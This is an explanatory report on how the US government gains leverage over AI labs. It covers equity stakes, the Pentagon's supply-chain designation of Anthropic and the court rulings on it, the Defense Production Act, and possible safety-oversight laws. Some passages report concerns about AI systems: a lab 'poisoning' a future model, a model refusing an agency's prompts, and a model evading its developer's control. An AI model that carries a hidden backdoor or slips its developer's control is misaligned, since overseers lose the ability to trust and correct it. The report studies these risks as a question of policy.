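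The Commerce Department has based more than a dozen chip and quantum computing deals on the CHIPS Act. Lincicome objects that this law does not expressly authorise the government to hold shares. The department's defenders could answer that an agency with the power to give a grant can ask for something in return. But Intel warned investors in its filing that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of its deal unauthorised or void. Unwinding the deal would require a decision about what to do with the government's shares, which are worth several times what it paid.

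Only one of the four agencies with stakes, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares, according to Roytburg. Congress set it up in 2018 to invest in developing countries, and it accounts for just six of the deals. A defence bill pending in August 2026 would expressly allow the Pentagon to take stakes, with some limits. Lincicome takes the bill as a sign that the Pentagon lacked this power before, though Congress may only want to remove doubt.

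### Proposals for AI labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic was staying out of a proposed public fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Later that month, Trump described the idea as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

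The best-known figure is Altman's 5%. In July the Financial Times reported that he was suggesting each leading AI company give that share of its equity to an American sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Altman says this would let the public share in AI's profits. Sebastian Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Council on Foreign Relations) mentions other possible motives, such as winning over Trump or securing government contracts.

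Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the government much larger stakes by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and push for ones it considered beneficial, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven companies at around $2.5 trillion and argues that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls the measure a tax, so a court would have to decide whether it was one.

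None of these proposals appears to have given the government a stake in a frontier lab by early December 2026, and Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. Anthropic's October filing describes no share class for the government. The newest target may be Nvidia, which supplies chips to the labs. CBS News cites a report that Trump has raised the idea of investing in it. Progressives are considering how a future Democratic president could use the existing stakes, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

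### What would 5% of Anthropic decide?

The founders' single share in Anthropic carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, which leaves at most 49.9% for all the Class A shares. If the government received 5% of the Class A shares and no other rights, it would have at most about 2.5% of the total vote.

| Government's part of Class A | Its share of the total vote | Founders' share |
|---|---|---|
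| 5% | 2.5% | 50.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50.1% |
| 100% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The founders would win in every row, even if all the other shareholders sided with the government. They would also win if the government's 5% were measured across the whole company, which would give it slightly more than 2.5% of the vote because Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes. The government would own about $48 billion of stock at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, more than its Intel stake was worth in October, but it could not choose a majority of the board either, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust does that.

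A consent right in Anthropic's charter would let the government stop the company from selling its model weights or moving its headquarters abroad, even if the government held only one share with no economic value. In principle, the charter could attach safety conditions to that share. Sanders's plan would also need special rights at Anthropic, because even half of the ordinary shares would not outvote the founders.

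### Objections and replies

Critics' most common complaint is favouritism. The Pentagon invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor unit, and three months later the company won two large agreements to expand missile production. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm has backed Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker in which the government also has a stake. Accounts in the President's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Roytburg notes that nobody has alleged insider trading, and that the White House says the President's children manage his assets in a trust. The L3Harris agreements do not prove favouritism either, since the Pentagon may simply have needed the missiles, but owning part of a bidder makes it much harder for the Pentagon to show that it chose fairly.

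CSIS points to a conflict between the government's roles as shareholder and regulator, for example when it sets export controls for an industry and owns part of one company in it. A similar conflict exists without a stake when the government takes a share of the revenue from sales it regulates. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December it allowed sales of more advanced chips in return for 25%. If the government owned 5% of every leading AI lab, it could lose money each time it delayed a dangerous model.

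Klaassen argues that the new stakes also lack an exit strategy, unlike the government's earlier stake in General Motors. The government took 60.8% of that company during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, sold the shares over the next few years and lost $10.5 billion. The Intel agreement has allowed the government to sell since August 2026, through offerings to a wide range of investors, but does not require it to. Lincicome wants Congress to set terms for selling the stakes, though he expects that a sale would also scare off private investors.

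There is no central record of the stakes, and private companies such as Vulcan Elements do not file public accounts. Budget rules generally count share purchases as spending but provide little means of recording later gains, so the rise in the value of the government's Intel shares appears in no budget document. The 2008 bailout fund, by contrast, had its own inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. FPRI (2025), a foreign policy research institute, recommends putting the stakes into a single professionally managed fund. This would fix the record-keeping and might reduce favouritism if the fund's managers were independent of the White House.

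Supporters reply that the public should share the profits when it takes the risk, and that some strategic industries cannot raise enough private money to compete with subsidised Chinese rivals. CSIS adds that a government stake can attract other investors. The public has profited on paper from its Intel stake, but it is too early to say whether the stake has improved chip supply, because Intel's foundry business was still losing a lot of money in August 2026. The Nation (2026) argues instead that public ownership could give citizens a say in how AI companies change work and public debate. The government would need voting or consent rights to provide this, and the Intel deal largely lacks them.

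### Are the stakes bids for control?

Klaassen calls the government's stakes "bids for control". The terms fit that description at U.S. Steel, where officials can veto plant closures and have threatened to do so, but not at Intel, where the government must usually vote with the board and gave up some of its earlier rights. The warrants do put pressure on Intel, but only over the foundry business. Many of the remaining deals are too new or too secret to judge.

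However, the government can pressure companies without using its shareholder rights. Trump publicly called for Tan's dismissal and threatened to withhold Intel's grants before the government owned any shares, according to Lincicome. In August 2025, when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, came to the White House to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Their leverage over Apple came from tariffs, but the Intel stake gave the government a financial reason to use it. The limits on how the government votes its Intel shares would not prevent such pressure.

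## Can powers aimed at foreign suppliers be used against an American lab?

The US government owns no shares in Anthropic, but in February 2026 it threatened to exclude the company from defence work unless it changed its terms. When Anthropic refused, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) used two laws that Congress wrote to deal with spies and saboteurs. One court has ruled against the department under the first law, and another has ruled for it under the second.

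### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for military customers to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. DCSA, which also checks cleared companies for foreign influence, had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

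In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

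At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

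Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's determination relied on both laws, and they send legal challenges to different courts.

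| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
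| Is bad intent needed? | Yes, in effect, under the California ruling | No, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
| Who can use it | Defence officials | The head of any federal executive agency |
| What they may do | Exclude a supplier or subcontractor from purchases for national security systems | Exclude a supplier or subcontractor from a wider range of technology purchases |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Similar steps, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases |
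| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days of notice |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) is the source for the 60-day limit. The 2018 law had rarely been used before, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

Neither definition mentions nationality. The case for limiting the laws to hostile suppliers therefore depends on words such as "adversary" and "maliciously", and on what worried Congress. A 2010 Senate report cited the globalisation of the technology industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

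### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled on them on August 27. She held that section 3252 applies to covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and the record gave no reason to expect sabotage from it.

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change once it is on the department's systems. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the department tests each new model before using it.

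The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. Hegseth did not explain in his letters to Congress which milder measures the department had considered.

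Two of Lin's findings were constitutional. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence included Michael's memo, which attributed the increased risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, citing Ralls's wind-farm case against CFIUS.

The government's other actions made its fears harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

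Lin did not accept every claim. She rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. It did not want judges to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

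On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2–1 in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Some accounts confuse the two sides, including the Clearinghouse's summary, which says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a risk. Someone probably left out "not".

The majority decided that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the ordinary meanings the majority used. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic would manipulate Claude if it trained a new version to refuse work that the department thought its contract allowed,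 even if it did this openly and for ethical reasons.

Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" something of this kind (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026) and gave officials extra deference because the question concerned national security.

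Henderson argued that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower threat.

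Both readings are plausible. "Maliciously" applies to only one of the acts on the list, which supports the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words before it.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts were reviewing action Hegseth took on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin found that the government was punishing speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the constitutional claims, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) suggests it did so because it thought the designation resulted from the refused contract terms.

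| Measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Lin held that eight civilian agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Upheld |

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Neither a decision on the request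 nor a settlement appears to be public as of early December.

### The military's case

Armed forces that build a model into their operations need to know that it will work when called on. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That could be unworkable in a fast-moving attack. The department also pointed to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

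An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

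The Pentagon has said it does not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. It was more concerned about who would set the limits.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but they are weaker reasons for a security designation. The department said it needed the designation to keep Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo did not mention subcontracting. The Justice Department also acknowledged in court that the Pentagon did not need the section 3252 designation to tell contractors not to use Claude, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply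 Chain Risk "Designation"*, an article from the law firm Wiley. Ordinary contract terms might therefore have been enough.

### Anthropic's case

If officials can designate a company a security risk for refusing a contract term, they can threaten a supplier with much more than the loss of the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. A company with less money might have accepted the term under this pressure.

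Speech is also at risk. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, thinks the appeal ruling turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing. It also thinks the court mistook open licensing terms for hostile acts and left technology companies less certain about the risks of defence work. CCIA joined a brief supporting Anthropic and represents companies that sell to the government, so it is not neutral.

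CCIA's concern is still reasonable, because software suppliers routinely restrict how customers may use their products. The ruling may prove narrower than CCIA fears if later courts apply it only to suppliers that could build their restrictions into the product. Anthropic's existing limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. But it could train a future model to refuse certain tasks, and so could any other AI developer.

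### What the designation did and did not control

The exclusion still in force lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, but it does not stop Anthropic from selling to other customers. The Justice Department told Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Those statements concerned the section 3252 designation, so the limits under the 2018 law may differ.

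The designation gave the government no shares in Anthropic and no say over its board. It did not require Anthropic to change its model, test it differently or hand over the weights. It also did not get Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" terms the government had asked for. The company raised $65 billion two months after Hegseth signed the determination, although Lin's injunction had by then suspended the most damaging measures.

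The designation may have affected other labs more than Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A lab that wants defence contracts now has a strong reason not to raise similar concerns, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell how many labs have dropped restrictions because of this case.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

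An exclusion can only deprive the military of a product, whereas the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains the CFIUS statute, lets the President compel a company to supply one. He can require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

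The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It is doubtful whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the Act would mean little if a company could avoid it by writing restrictions into its standard contract.

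An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because the government would have been asking for a product that did not yet exist. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so the courts have not had to decide either point.

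## Could these tools be used to oversee AI safety?

The Pentagon's designation placed no safety duties on Anthropic, but mitigation agreements and FOCI arrangements contain clauses that could place such duties on a lab. Most of these clauses would adapt fairly well to AI safety, but the laws that let a government impose them mostly do not apply to American-owned labs.

### Security clauses and safety tasks

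| Clause in a security agreement | Safety task it could serve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government-approved directors | A board committee that oversees safety and can delay a model | Directors depend on what managers tell them |
| Technology control plan, which sets out who may see or move sensitive technology | Protection of model weights | It does nothing about a dangerous model that the lab itself releases |
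| Security officer inside the company | A team that checks whether safeguards work | The officer is an employee of the lab |
| Outside monitor | Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities | Evaluators have no complete list of what to look for |
| Consent right | Approval before a large training run, a release or internal use | Someone has to define which runs and models need approval |
| Shutdown clause | Stopping a run or withdrawing a model | Nobody can withdraw weights that others have copied |

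Protecting weights is the closest match between national-security controls and AI safety, because a lab has to guard the same files whoever might steal them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that all frontier developers secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats. To serve AI safety, a technology control plan written with one foreign owner in mind would have to be extended to all staff and to the lab's own AI agents, which may have access to the systems that store the weights.

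Outside monitoring is less directly applicable to AI safety. TikTok's monitor would have checked whether the company followed written rules, such as letting Oracle inspect an update before release. A model evaluator has to find out what a new model can do, and failing to find a dangerous ability in testing does not prove that the model has none.

Of these tools, government-approved directors would need the most new expertise to oversee AI safety. In a company under FOCI, an outside director mostly judges whether a foreign owner could see or influence something it should not. A safety director would have to judge whether a model that does not exist yet will be dangerous, and would get most of the evidence from managers who want to train it. Such directors would need their own technical staff, or evaluators who reported to them directly.

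Leading AI companies have already agreed in writing to a similar structure. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. These correspond closely to the security officer, auditor and security committee in a mitigation agreement. However, the accord creates no legal duties, so officials cannot reject a director or fine a company that ignores its auditor.

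### Where each legal power stops

CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that arise from a foreign investment. Negotiated conditions can go further, as they did for U.S. Steel, and a lab that badly wanted a foreign investor might accept safety testing. But the lab could also avoid review by keeping the investor passive or raising the money at home. Britain's law covers domestic as well as foreign buyers, but it still applies only when there is a deal.

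DCSA can require a proxy board or outside directors only if a company is under foreign influence and wants classified work. A lab under foreign influence can therefore avoid this requirement by giving up classified work.

A golden share needs the owners' agreement, so the government has to offer something in return, as it did when it approved a merger for U.S. Steel. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* lists the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and the conversion of agency loans into shares as the routes to other stakes. Such offers may not tempt the richest labs much. The $8.9 billion Intel received is less than 7% of what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026.

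A lab excluded from procurement for having an unreliable model could go on training that model and selling it to everyone else.

Other laws are somewhat better suited to overseeing AI safety. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the powers that American officials might use to license AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release. Its short answer to whether existing powers could support such a system is "no". It ranks CFIUS review among the "somewhat less promising" options, below the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers.

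Export controls can affect work inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export. If the Commerce Department put the weights of the most capable models back on its control list, a lab might need licences before some of its foreign engineers could work on them. This could slow the lab down, but the delay would depend on its employees' nationality rather than on how dangerous the model is.

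The Defense Production Act might offer a more direct method. Bullock and colleagues write that the government could in theory reserve scarce chips for labs that met its safety conditions, or order other labs to put different work first. They consider this unlikely and call it an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act. When they wrote, no administration had used the Act's power to allocate resources since the end of the Cold War, and officials had used the Act during the COVID pandemic to increase production rather than restrict it. Lawfare reported that Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, so any such order after that would depend on a renewal.

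### A dangerous training run

Suppose an American lab plans a 90-day training run. Its tests on smaller models suggest that the new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A foreign state fund bought 5% of the lab two years ago and receives only financial reports. The lab also has a classified contract, for which it maintains a separate version of its current model. Officials learn of the plan a week before the run begins.

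| Power | Could it delay the run? | On what ground? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | No | None, because the stake is passive | No delay |
| FOCI rules | No | Foreign influence, but only over the classified work | No delay to the commercial run |
| Procurement exclusion | No | Risk to government systems | No delay, though the lab could lose its contract |
| Golden share | Only if the lab had already granted a consent right over training | Whatever grounds its charter allowed | Until the government consented |
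| Export controls | Partly, if the technology was on the control list | Access by foreign staff | Until the lab obtained licences or reassigned the staff |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly, if in force | National defence | Until officials lifted the order or a court suspended it |

The foreign investment fund and the classified contract make almost no difference, because the fund could neither cause nor prevent the danger and the contract covers a different model.

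An observer seat for the fund would let CFIUS review its stake. CFIUS can impose interim measures during a review, and might order the lab to keep the fund's observer away from anything about the new model. It would have trouble justifying an order to postpone training, since the lab could remove the foreign risk by ending the observer's access. Opening a review would not by itself stop the training run, and a review can take 120 days, so the lab could finish training a month before the review ended.

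CFIUS would have more influence if the fund wanted to buy another 10% with a board seat before the training run. CFIUS could then make its approval conditional on a test of the lab's security, and the lab might wait several months for the money. The legal ground would still be the risk that the fund would steal or misuse the model. A lab that did not need the money could decline it and start training on schedule.

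In practice, officials would probably call the chief executive and ask for a delay. A lab that valued its government contracts might agree to wait a few weeks. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 even under an explicit threat, so a government could not count on a lab agreeing.

### Shares, policy levers and voluntary agreements

Several writers have considered how a government could gain more influence over labs without buying them outright. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of public ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight. This distinction is useful for judging current proposals. A fund of non-voting shares could pay every American a dividend but would leave a lab's managers free to train what they liked. A single share with a consent right over training could give the government control over what a lab trains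 without paying the public a dividend.

Senator Sanders's bill is meant to do both. Avi-Yonah (2026) writes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed that the government take shares in AI companies instead of a traditional corporate tax. They mainly wanted to raise money for the costs of mass layoffs, but also to reduce other harms from AI.

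*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website Schneier on Security, argues that a government's financial stake in companies conflicts with regulating them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and the essay argues that dependence on those companies has held back the government's climate policy. The same could happen with AI labs, but the risk is smaller if the government's share carries consent rights and no dividends, because it would lose no investment income by using those rights.

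Cheng's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) predicts that national-security concerns will push the US government to take control of AI labs gradually, through a combination of policy levers, with full nationalisation as a last resort. The post forecasts this policy but does not recommend it. In a reply to a reader, Cheng adds that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains.

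Events since 2024 partly support the forecast. The government has threatened a lab, excluded it from defence work and discussed taking shares in several others. But the Pentagon used its strongest threats to make Anthropic remove restrictions, so greater government control does not necessarily make models safer.

A government could also negotiate safety terms directly with the labs. The White House accord is a step in that direction, and so is a voluntary testing framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

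To turn these promises into something like a mitigation agreement, the government would need inspection rights and penalties, and the labs would want something in return, which could include protection from antitrust suits. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the President can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a legal defence for what they do under the agreement. Bullock and colleagues suggest that labs could use such an agreement to share safety standards, pause, or set a pace for larger training runs. Because these agreements are voluntary, a lab that did not want to slow down could stay out.

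### What new legislation would add

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law that would not depend on foreign investors, government contracts or the labs' consent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause in AI development but wants Congress to slow it down enough to make it safer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the main provisions:

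- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
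- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days after training each model.
- Congress would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three provisions resemble clauses in a security agreement. The last two have no close equivalent there because CFIUS tries to control who gets a technology, not how fast an American company improves it.

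In the training-run example, officials could use this law to delay the run before it began, and the risk of a biological weapon would be a clear ground for doing so. The length of the delay would depend on the administrative process that Congress created.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have been narrower. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), citing a copy obtained by Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

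By this account, the draft might not have delayed the training run, because the judge would decide whether a finished model could be released. The draft would also have barred every other federal department from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If Congress passed that clause, officials could no longer repurpose the Defense Production Act or a similar power to impose a pause. The Pentagon could presumably still refuse to buy the model.

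Congress could also regulate the developers as companies instead of writing separate rules for each model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes this approach. The United States already regulates finance and insurance this way because risky products in those industries change quickly. This approach would keep the most useful feature of a security agreement, its focus on a company's board, staff and systems, without requiring a foreign owner.

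Amodei's plan has little support so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

Critics also have reason to distrust a plan from a leading developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei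 agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public. Anthropic also says it has delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. This shows that a lab can delay training by two months, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself.

### Do officials have the skill?

Most of the objections to security tools also apply to new legislation, including the concern that officials may not understand the models well enough to know when to intervene. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds this weakness in a proposed framework for mandatory tests by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective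 as CAISI's staff and equipment allowed.

Independent evaluators would help, but the country may not have enough of them. If labs paid private evaluators, as Anthropic's draft allowed, the evaluators would have a reason to avoid upsetting their clients. The institute suggests that government tests could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. According to Bullock and colleagues, the government could recruit testers under the Defense Production Act, which lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service and pay higher salaries.

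### Secrecy and political misuse

CFIUS keeps nearly everything about its cases confidential, so copying its methods would make safety decisions hard to check. The August testing framework already has this problem, because the threshold for which models it covers is classified. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls the government's stakes in companies "ad hoc, opaque" and contrasts them with the funds that Norway and Singapore created by law.

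Some secrecy is necessary because an attacker could learn from a full test report how to misuse a model. Amodei proposes that companies share the most sensitive information only with evaluators or regulators. The public could still see what standards a model had to meet if the criteria were published, and evaluators could publish a summary of the results. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators about evidence too sensitive to publish.

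A government could also use safety as an excuse to punish a company or influence what its models tell people. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns about federal ownership of companies that shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe". The R Street Institute argues that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline", and rejects a golden share in AI labs as a compromise. These objections are stronger against a large shareholding or a board seat than against a narrow consent right, such as one covering only the sale of model weights. The best evidence for these objections is Judge Lin's finding that the government had used a security law to punish Anthropic for its speech.

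Court review would give some protection, especially if officials had to go to a judge before blocking a model, as in Anthropic's draft. After a CFIUS order or a supply-chain designation, by contrast, the company has to sue and may lose business while it waits. But judges often defer to officials on national security, and a lab has nothing to appeal if an official only makes a threatening phone call.

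### A government that wants faster AI

The government may also not want to slow a lab down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the White House's terms for AI companies in September 2026 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An administration with this view would probably approve a dangerous training run if a consent right let it decide. It could also use its power over directors to replace any who wanted to delay a model.

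A statute could reduce this danger by requiring officials to act when a model failed a published test, and a later administration might use powers that this one ignored. But officials who oppose intervention could set a very high standard for "unacceptable" risk, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule them. Independent evaluators could warn the public, though they could not stop the run. Published criteria would at least show when officials had approved a model that did not meet the criteria.
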